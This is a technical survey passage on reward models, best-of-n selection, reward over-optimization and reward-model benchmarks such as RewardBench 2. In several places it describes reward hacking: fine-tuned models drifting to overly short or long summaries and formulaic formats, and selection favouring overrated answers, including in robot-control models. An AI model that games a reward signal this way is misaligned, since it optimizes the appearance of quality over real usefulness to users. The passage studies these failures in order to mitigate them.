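Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google were less optimistic after training reward models on human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), they pretrained a language model five times from different random starting points, then turned each copy into five reward models, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. For each size and task, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 answers more than half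 the time.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than single reward models. Neither kind eliminated over-optimization. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models had learned the same preferences from the same data, as in the third row of the table. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members to an ensemble cancels their independent errors but leaves the bias they share.

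Eisenstein and colleagues also had to deal with the arbitrary zero point of the scores. If one reward model scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest, so a rule that takes the lowest score ignores the other models. They added a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Taking the lowest score still did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, so the best rule for one set-up may not be the best for another.

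One way to get more variety is to combine reward models from different developers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, collected three human labels for each of 27,500 images and compared them with the scores of existing reward models. PickScore, the best single model, ranked an image that matched its prompt above one that didn't 76% of the time. They then compared each image's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". This raised the figure to 78%, and adding a second reward model, ImageReward, raised it to 82%. An image model fine-tuned with the improved scores won twice as many human comparisons as one fine-tuned with the original scores.

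Ensembles also take more compute, because every member scores every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this compute by giving one network several output layers and using the lowest of their scores. Because the members share the rest of the network, they are more likely to make the same mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead keeps a single reward model and makes the selection rule more conservative.

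### Where the peak lies with newer reward models

The best n is easier to find if quality has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, under best-of-n selection, any bounded measure of quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the only good answers are those the reward model ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles, plus the top 0.01%. The chance of returning a good answer rises from 40% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 3, falls to 1% at n = 100, and rises to 63% at n = 10,000. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises, which is plausible for averages over many prompts.

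Khalaf and colleagues also measured over-optimization, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and the same judge as Coste and colleagues. Their reward models had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, quality rose to a peak and then fell. When a reward model consistently disagreed with the judge, quality was highest without any selection.

For mathematics and programming problems, correctness can replace the judge. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports results for several of the highest-ranked reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct, first for all problems and then for those where over-optimization occurred:

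| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Affected problems, n = 32 | Affected problems, best n tested | Affected problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% (n = 256) | 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% (n = 512) | 17.9% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% (n = 256) | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 19.0% (n = 32) | 5.7% |

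Average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, but on one group of problems accuracy fell sharply as n grew. The size of this fall needs some caution, because the group includes only problems where accuracy fell. The samples also came from a fixed pool of 10,000 answers per problem, so at the largest n the result often depended on the single highest-scoring answer in the pool.

The paper explains the fall as a race between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. If scores follow bell curves, the highest of n is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n). Write m_c and s_c for the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and m_w and s_w for those of the incorrect answers. If m_c is higher than m_w but s_w is larger than s_c, the incorrect answers catch up at about

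$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(m_c - m_w)^2}{2(s_w - s_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The peak n* is about 7 if the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 2, but about 3,000 if it is 1.5. Because the peak is so sensitive to the spread of the scores, it is hard to recommend one n for all problems. Correct answers had the higher mean and the smaller spread in 71% of cases, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall on most problems. Since average accuracy kept rising, either many of those falls must come after n = 8,192, or real scores must have thinner upper tails than a bell curve.

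The same problem occurs outside language, in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as n grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates, adding some randomness to the choice helped only modestly.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated OpenAI's experiment for open-ended prompts, with a much larger judge and far more data. The judge, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true quality reached at any n.

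This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in the researchers' model, give no information about any others, so the largest possible gain is about that of picking the best of 2M random answers. This gain grows very slowly with M. When M rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the square root of its logarithm rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

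For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, but the plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, so this test barely distinguishes the two. Both fit far better than a formula in which the gain is proportional to M. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so a reward model trained on more comparisons can support a larger n. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

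## Whether taking the top score is the best rule: the proofs of 2025 and 2026

When quality falls at large n, a developer can reduce n or change the rule that picks the answer. Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about whether changing the rule helps. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can fall well short of what is possible and propose a more cautious rule. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that no rule does much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Both results can hold because the papers use different measures of the reward model's errors and different definitions of success.

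### Coverage

Both papers compare selection with an ideal model that gives better answers than the base model. Selection can imitate the ideal model only if the base model sometimes writes the same answers. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient. If π\* is the ideal model and ρ the base model, the coefficient is

$$C = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\,\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

C is the average, over the ideal model's answers, of how many times more likely the ideal model is to give each answer than the base model is. If the ideal model always gives the same answer, and the base model gives it once in 50 tries, C is 50. A high C means poor coverage.

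A stricter version uses the largest ratio instead of the average. Suppose the ideal model gives a sound answer 99% of the time and a brilliant one 1% of the time, while the base model gives the sound answer half the time and the brilliant one once in 10,000 tries. The ideal model is then about 2 times as likely as the base model to give the sound answer and 100 times as likely to give the brilliant one. The average ratio, weighted by how often the ideal model gives each answer, is about 3, while the largest is 100. Best-of-n has much better guarantees when the largest ratio is small.

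### Why best-of-n can lose average quality

Huang and colleagues define success as high average true quality. They write ε² for the average squared difference between an answer's score and its true quality, taken over the base model's answers. If quality runs from 0 to 1, then best-of-n falls short of the ideal model by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the risk that none of the n answers is good enough, and the second is the risk of picking an overrated answer. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the terms are:

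| n | Too few good answers | Overrated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 54 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |

The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as probable as it was under the base model. The average squared error among selected answers can therefore be as high as nε², or an error of √n·ε. In the worst case, nearly all the reward model's error falls on a few answers that turn up about once in n draws. With these numbers and n = 10,000, one answer in 10,000 could be worthless and still get a perfect score, and best-of-n would usually select it.

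The best n balances the two risks and gives a loss of about (Cε²)^(1/3), or 0.07 in the example. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a loss much below √(Cε²), or 0.02, and they construct cases in which best-of-n can't reduce the loss to that level at any n. The developer can adjust only n, and a small n misses good answers while a large n picks overrated ones.

### The chi-squared rule

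By a standard inequality, the average scoring error on a model's answers is at most √C′·ε, where C′ is that model's own coverage coefficient, calculated in the same way. A rule can therefore limit the damage from overrated answers by keeping C′ low. The alternative from Huang and colleagues does this by maximizing the average score minus a penalty of β(C′ − 1)/2. Here (C′ − 1)/2 is their version of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.

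The best solution multiplies each answer's base probability by

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above the cutoff, the weight rises in a straight line with the score. The exponential weights that come from a KL penalty let one extreme score dominate all the others.

To apply the rule:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
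2. Find the λ for which the N weights average 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Go through the answers in random order and accept each with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score. Answers below the cutoff have no chance.
4. Return the first accepted answer.

For the four equally likely answers used throughout, with β = 1 and R = 1.2, the cutoff is −0.9:

| Score | Weight | Chance of acceptance when reached | Probability of being returned |
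|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.62 | 0.325 |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.150 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller β makes the rule favor high-scoring answers more strongly. At β = 0.5 the cutoff rises to −0.2, and the rule returns one of the top two answers, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30.

The rule needs roughly R/β samples. Drawing more doesn't make it favour high-scoring answers more strongly, because only β controls that. For any fixed β, quality stays above a guaranteed level however large N becomes, though it can still fall towards that level from a higher one. Imitating the KL version by the same accept-or-reject procedure would take at least e^(R/β) samples. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 22,000 samples instead of 10, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

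### What happened in the experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and chemistry questions with checkable answers, using about 20,000 samples per question. They compared it with best-of-8,192. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics, relative to a single answer:

| Reward model, from smallest to largest | Chi-squared rule | Best-of-8,192 |
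|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | +4% | −12% |
| Gemma-based | +25% | +22% |
| Llama-based | +57% | +58% |
| ArmoRM | +53% | +64% |

With the weakest reward model, the chi-squared rule turned a loss into a small gain. With the strongest, its caution cost about 10 points.

The comparison gives the new rule an advantage, because the researchers chose the best β but not the best n. They report that the new rule and best-of-n perform similarly when n is also well chosen. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as mostly favouring best-of-n, either in accuracy or in the number of samples.

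The theory predicts this result. When answers are either right or wrong, the best model spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers. The ratio of its probability to the base model's is then the same for every correct answer, so the two versions of coverage are equal and well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference when quality has many levels, as in grading whole proofs. They tried one open-ended benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, but the results were too noisy to separate the methods.

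### Two measures of error

Sriraman and Block object that squared error is the wrong measure for best-of-n. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer gets the top score. Developers also train reward models on comparisons, so the data contain no true quality scores to compare the model's scores with. Sriraman and Block propose counting how often the reward model puts two random answers from the base model in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if the reward model scores the answers as equal when their true quality differs, or the reverse.

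The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose the base model writes four answers equally often, and two reward models score them:

| | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.52 | 0.130 | 0.46 |
| Second answer | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| Third answer | 0.48 | 0.120 | 0.50 |
| Fourth answer | 0.46 | 0.115 | 0.52 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.135 | 0.002 |
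| Random pairs in the wrong order | | 0% | 75% |

A has 68 times B's squared error, but it orders every pair of different answers correctly, while B orders them all wrongly. Such pairs make up 75% of random pairs, and the rest contain the same answer twice. When n is large, taking the top score selects the best answer with A's scores and the worst with B's.

Whether B's mistake matters depends on the goal. It lowers quality by only 0.06 points but reduces the win rate against the base model from 87.5% to 12.5%. Sriraman and Block define success as win rate because that is how most developers evaluate open-ended answers.

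Win rate has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. If a reward model misplaces one answer in 10,000, it still orders 99.98% of random pairs correctly. But if that answer tells a patient to take a fatal dose, the average quality may be terrible, even though the answer lowers the win rate no more than any other loss. Sriraman and Block prove that when quality has no fixed range, a low rate of wrongly ordered pairs doesn't limit how far average quality can fall.

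### Why best-of-n is optimal for win rate

The proof also starts from the fact that best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the reward model misorders a share e of random pairs, it therefore misorders at most a share n·e of the pairs that match a selected answer with a random one. This limits the loss from over-optimization.

The proof that selection finds good answers compares best-of-n with a hypothetical rule that has access to the ideal model. This rule picks one of the same n samples so as to imitate a version of the ideal model that makes no answer more than M times as probable as the base model does. When n is several times M, the imitation almost always succeeds. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer in the same batch, so its answer scores at least as high under the reward model.

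The capped version leaves out some of the ideal model's probability, and this excess is the paper's measure of coverage. In the example of the sound and brilliant answers, a cap of M = 2 leaves out only about 1%, although the strict coverage coefficient was 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total loss in win rate is at most

$$n\,e + \text{excess above } n$$

Sriraman and Block prove that no rule can do much better by constructing cases where a small group of answers has higher true quality than its scores suggest. A rule that uses only scores can't identify these answers, so it rarely returns them, while the ideal model returns them often. The unavoidable loss matches that of well-tuned best-of-n up to a logarithmic factor. The cases that Huang and colleagues used against best-of-n don't work here because they depend on rare answers of very high quality, which hardly affect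 a win rate.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average true quality | Win rate against the base model |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared error | Share of random pairs in the wrong order |
| Coverage | Average probability ratio | Probability above M times the base model's |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
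| Best-of-n with a very large n | Can over-optimize | Can over-optimize |

Neither set of guarantees is very informative about a typical reward model. One that orders 80% of pairs correctly has e = 0.2, so from n = 5 upwards the limit on the loss is 100% or more. In practice, selection often keeps helping at much larger n, because real errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way. The proofs compare rules in the worst case and don't predict how well any of them will do on ordinary prompts.

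Sriraman and Block extend the result to win rates against other models, but only if the opposing model writes no answer more than L times as often as the base model does. The upper limit on the loss from over-optimization then grows by a factor of L. A much stronger opponent may often write answers that the base model almost never would, which would make L very large.

### Choosing at random from the top

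Sriraman and Block agree that a large n can cause over-optimization, and their simple remedy is to draw n answers, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of these at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the user gets a random answer from the top 100. No answer is more than M times as probable as it would be in a single draw, however large n is.

An answer drawn at random from the top 1/M, as ranked by the reward model, outscores a random answer with probability 1 − 1/(2M). For M = 10 this is 95%, the same as for best-of-19. But best-of-19 can make a rare, overrated answer up to 19 times as probable, while drawing from the top tenth can make it at most 10 times as probable.

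A simplified version of an example from their proof shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose 90% of answers are ordinary, 9% are good, and 1% are bad but get the highest score. The reward model still orders 98% of random pairs correctly. Ordinary answers score 0 and bad ones score 1, and the good ones score either 0.2 or 0.9. The win rates against the base model, judged by true quality, are:

| Rule | Good answers score 0.2 | Good answers score 0.9 |
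|---|---|---|
| Best-of-18 (the best n) | 72% | 72% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chi-squared rule, best β, many samples | 62% | 85% |
| Random choice from the top tenth, many samples | 86% | 86% |

The two rules that use only the order of the scores do equally well in both columns. The chi-squared rule does worse when good answers score 0.2, because it gives the bad answers five times as much weight. Sriraman and Block make such gaps more extreme to prove that the chi-squared rule's loss can exceed the top-fraction rule's by any factor.

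In this example, best-of-18 loses more than twice as much as the top-tenth rule, relative to always giving a good answer. The theorem's sense of "optimal" allows this gap because it ignores constant factors. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block give no experiments showing how often the difference matters, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless someone needs a rule that is safe at any N.

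### Softening the choice, or choosing n from labels

Soft best-of-n selection also adds randomness, but it picks each sampled answer with a probability proportional to e^(score/λ), so the sizes of the scores matter. If the four samples score 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0, the top answer has probability 0.56 at λ = 1 and 0.96 at λ = 0.25.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the rule approximates the target of reinforcement learning, which treats the scores as accurate. In the example with 1% bad answers, soft selection with very many samples and the best λ wins only 50% of the time if good answers score 0.2, and 78% if they score 0.9. Exponential weights favour the overrated answers even more than the chi-squared rule does.

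Khalaf and colleagues, whose work on the winner's curse came up earlier, keep the selection rule and tune its strength. Their HedgeTune algorithm uses answers of known quality to find the point where more selection stops helping. For best-of-n, we can derive the condition from the ranks. If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u, quality peaks when

$$\text{average of } q(u)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \ln u\right) = 0$$

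where the average is over selected answers. The bracket is positive for answers that become more common as n grows, and negative for those that become rarer. At n = 18, only answers in the top 5.4% of the ranking become more common. The peak comes when the quality gained from them equals the quality lost from the rest.

Best-of-n tuned this way is still best-of-n, so it improves only on best-of-n with a badly chosen n. The developer also needs labels of true quality to tune it.

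Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. The chance that all n answers fall below rank u is uⁿ, and averaging this over a Poisson distribution with mean μ gives e^(μ(u−1)). The ranks therefore get almost exactly the exponential weights that a KL penalty requires. If the scores themselves are evenly spread, the rule closely matches the target of reinforcement learning.

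### Adapting to the spread of scores

A single level of caution may not suit every prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it to how the scores are distributed near the maximum. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of answers within d of the maximum is about d^(1/κ). About 22% of answers then score within 0.01 of the maximum if κ is 3, but only one in ten billion does if κ is 0.2.

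They call a large κ a heavy tail. Here the term describes how many answers have high scores, whereas in the earlier simulation it described the reward model's errors.

The method estimates κ with the Hill estimator, which takes the few answers closest to the maximum, divides the next closest answer's distance from the maximum by each of theirs, and averages the natural logarithms of the ratios. For example, distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, followed by 0.08, give ratios of 8, 4 and 2 and a κ of about 1.4. Distances of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45, followed by 0.50, give a κ of about 0.17.

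When κ is small, high scores are rare and the method behaves more like best-of-n, since a cautious rule would seldom return one of them. When κ is large, it moves towards the chi-squared rule. A setting α controls the change. An answer with a lead of x gets a weight of

$$\big(1 + (\alpha - 1)\,x\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 it is the linear weight of the chi-squared rule. For a lead of 3, the weight is about 20 near α = 1, 6.25 at α = 1.5 and 4 at α = 2.

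Hsu and colleagues report that their method does better than fixed strategies, including best-of-n, on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks with several combinations of models. Fixed strategies treat every prompt alike, so they are easier to beat than best-of-n with n tuned for each prompt. The spread of the scores is also not enough to tell whether the scores are right. An easy question may have many answers near the maximum because most of them are correct, and in that case caution doesn't improve the result.

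### Asking the base model too

The base model's own probabilities offer some protection against overrated answers that are also unusual. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add them to the score. Their method ranks or samples the answers by

$$(\alpha - 1)\ln \rho(y) + \beta\, r(y)$$

Suppose one answer has a log-probability of −20 and a score of 1.0, and another has −30 and 1.3. With α = β = 1, only the scores count, so the second is chosen. With α = 1.1, the totals are −1.0 and −1.7, so the first is chosen. An α above 1 also tends to favour short answers, because each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability and long answers therefore usually have lower ones.

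The same formula can combine several language models and reward models, each with its own weight. To set the weights, Wang and colleagues collect candidates for a small number of prompts, mark which are correct, and adjust the weights to raise the average quality of the selected answers. A reward model that consistently scores bad answers above good ones can get a negative weight.

As with ensembles of reward models, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. In a simplified calculation for yes-or-no questions, each model is right 84% of the time. Combining four models with independent errors raises accuracy to 98%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, accuracy with four models is 90%, and adding more models cannot raise it above about 92%.

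Wang and colleagues tested the method on questions about images and on mathematics problems. They report that calibration made selection more robust to over-optimization without reducing performance. Like HedgeTune, the method needs examples with known answers, which could also be used to choose n.

### When preferences form a cycle

All these rules assume that one number can represent how good an answer is. But a group's preferences can form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce, even if each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

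*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Its Best-of-Nash method draws N answers and estimates this share for every pair. It then calculates the mixture of answers that no single answer in the batch beats more than half the time (a Nash equilibrium, in game theory) and returns an answer drawn at random from that mixture.

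Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons gives B and C the same score and A a lower one. If selection returns B, 60% of people would have preferred A. If it returns C, 70% would have preferred B. The equilibrium returns A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Each of the three wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

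Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 runs of the preference model, or 2,016 for 64 answers, while best-of-64 needs 64 scores. Finding the exact equilibrium also becomes slow for large N. Hosseini and colleagues therefore offer a faster approximation, Nash mirror descent. It starts by giving all answers equal probability, repeatedly raises the probability of answers that do well against the current mixture, and averages the mixtures from all the steps.

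They prove that both methods come close to the true equilibrium if the preference model is accurate and coverage is good. But they measure coverage by its worst value over all possible models, which equals 1 divided by the base model's probability of its least likely answer. For long texts this number is extremely large, so the guarantee is useful only when there are few possible answers.

On three preference datasets, both methods did substantially better than the base model, and on summaries of Reddit posts they matched the win rate of fine-tuned models. Best-of-n also beats the base model, so these gains don't show an advantage over well-tuned best-of-n. If one answer beats all the others, Best-of-Nash always returns it, as does best-of-n with correct scores. Best-of-Nash can therefore outperform best-of-n only when no answer beats all the others, or when the preference model judges pairs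 more accurately than a reward model scores single answers.

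## Choosing a scorer today: RewardBench 2

Every selection rule relies on the reward model's scores, so a developer has to choose a reward model first. The most direct test is to select answers with each candidate and have people judge the results, but that takes too much human time to repeat for dozens of reward models. Most developers start with a benchmark, a set of prompts with answers already marked as good or bad. *RewardBench*, released in March 2024, gave each prompt one good answer and one bad one. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on it, and its scores had become hard to interpret. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 leading reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently bring better results on seven newer benchmarks.

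### One good answer among four

The Allen Institute for AI released a harder successor, RewardBench 2, in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions that people had typed into a chatbot. Many older benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models, so a reward model that does well on both may do so because of the overlap. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty widely used tests to rule this out.

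Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the good answer the highest score. This is best-of-4 selection with a known right answer. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. The last column of the table gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that had the highest score in the paper:

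| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is wrong | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They help with a request that a model should refuse | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4% |
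| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are right | 81.2% |

The overall score, here 84.1%, is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 prompts with precise instructions together count as much as the 495 in the focus domain.

The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Suppose the right answers score between 3 and 4. If the best wrong answer scores 2.5, the order is correct, but the gap of 0.5 between right and wrong is smaller than the spread of 1 among the right answers, so the reward model gets only part of the credit. It would get full credit if the best wrong answer scored 1.5. Favouring one right answer matters little for best-of-n selection, where any right answer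 will do. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a strong preference for "red" over "green" would teach the model to always say "red".

Malik and colleagues decided which answers were good mostly by checking them rather than by asking people which they preferred. Programs checked whether answers followed the precise instructions, and the researchers verified every mathematics problem by hand. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, which removed about 30% of the examples. RewardBench 2 therefore measures how well a reward model finds correct answers, and correctness is only part of what people want from a chatbot.

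Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. INF-ORM, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the good answer above three bad ones instead of one. If a model scores the good answer above each bad one 95.1% of the time, and its errors are independent, it scores the good answer above all three only 86% of the time. The format could therefore explain up to about half of INF-ORM's drop, and the harder questions must explain the rest.

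### Good selectors that trained badly

Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts real use by having 113 reward models select the best of 16 answers on seven tests, covering areas such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average result on these tests was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

That figure depends partly on including some very bad reward models. The paper gives individual results for 17, three of which the researchers had deliberately spoiled by reversing training labels. The correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.92 across all 17, but 0.66 without the spoiled ones, so the benchmark is better at identifying a bad scorer than at ranking several good ones. Six of the seven tests have checkable answers, and all the samples came from a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B after training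 on demonstrations. The researchers tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of scorer didn't matter much.

They then used the same 17 reward models to fine-tune Tulu with PPO. Tulu scored 54.1 before this training, on a different set of tests from the one used for selection:

| Starting model and data for the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
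|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Training with the best selector raised Tulu's score by only 0.4 points, while training with a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised it by 6.1. Among the reward models that started from Tulu and learned from Tulu's prompts, the benchmark score hardly mattered once it was above about 50. The mismatches in origin and prompts discussed with WebGPT mattered far more. The mismatch in origin affected the reward models that started from Llama 8B Instruct, even though Tulu descends from the same version of Llama. The mismatch in prompts affected the Tulu-based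 reward models that had learned only from the Skywork data.

The experiments establish this effect but not its cause. Reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they started from, which may help explain it. Selection is limited to answers that Tulu already writes, but PPO can keep pushing Tulu towards whatever a Llama-based scorer scores highly. The spread of the scores, which affects reinforcement learning but not selection, may also contribute. Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to apply the best reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished network.

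### The leading scores in 2026

By late 2026 the leading published scores on RewardBench 2 were in the mid-80s. Some came from ordinary reward models and others from language models that write out a judgement. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, present a system of the second kind and compare it with earlier scorers. The table adds the experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that Liu and colleagues trained on more data:

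| Scorer | How it judges | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, experimental version | One number per answer | 86.5 |
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | Written judgement with checklists and tools | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | One number per answer | 84.1 |
| Auto-Rubric, using Qwen3-32B | Written judgement with set criteria | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Written judgement, no special system | 81.1 |

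A small reward model from July 2025 was still close to the top more than a year later. But its average score doesn't show weaknesses that matter to particular users. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge with written criteria scored 81.9% on precise instructions, against 64.1% for Skywork. On safety, the judge scored 72.4% and Skywork 96.7%. On another benchmark, which involves ranking several answers by how well they follow instructions, Skywork's correlation with the correct order was only 0.13, compared with 0.52 for Skill-RM. Lambert, who worked on RewardBench 2, told VentureBeat that users should look at the dimensions that matter most to them, not at a single overall score.

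Other benchmarks come closer to selection with a larger n. PPE Correctness, one of the tests used in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), has 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions. On its five tasks, selection with the Skywork-Reward-V2 models kept improving as n grew, except when the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored answers to hard science questions. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. A scorer has to pick the best report or, in a stricter version, rank them all correctly.

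Reward models with high scores can still make a poor ensemble if they share the same errors. In *PoEM* (2026), a weighted sum of five smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 models explained 87% of the variation in the 8-billion-parameter version's scores for answers to the same prompt, while nine reward models from other groups explained only 55%. The Skywork models learned from the same preference data, so they probably share many errors.

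### Labels from people and labels from AI

Many current reward models learn mostly from comparisons made by language models, whereas InstructGPT's learned entirely from human rankings. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 pairs, all judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs chosen from existing datasets. The Tulu data gave better results on factuality, and the Skywork data gave better results on safety and focus. Using both gave the best average for every language model they tried. Training for two passes sometimes helped, although OpenAI had found in 2022 that a second pass quickly led to overfitting.

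Skywork-Reward-V2 combines human and AI labels on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. Then they trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The checking began with about a million pairs and eight rounds of the following loop:

1. Annotators verify a set of comparisons, called the gold set. They must use a search engine to check facts and have code executed to see whether it works. They may consult AI assistants, but the final decision is theirs.
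2. The team trains a reward model on labels from language models, called the silver set, and tests it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, a program looks for similar unchecked pairs, and it looks for more of them where the reward model did badly. If the reward model chose the wrong answer, it fetches eight. If the reward model gave the right answer a 60% chance of winning, it fetches four, and at 95% only one.
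4. Several language models label the new pairs. Their instructions include similar examples that annotators have already judged, and the majority decides.

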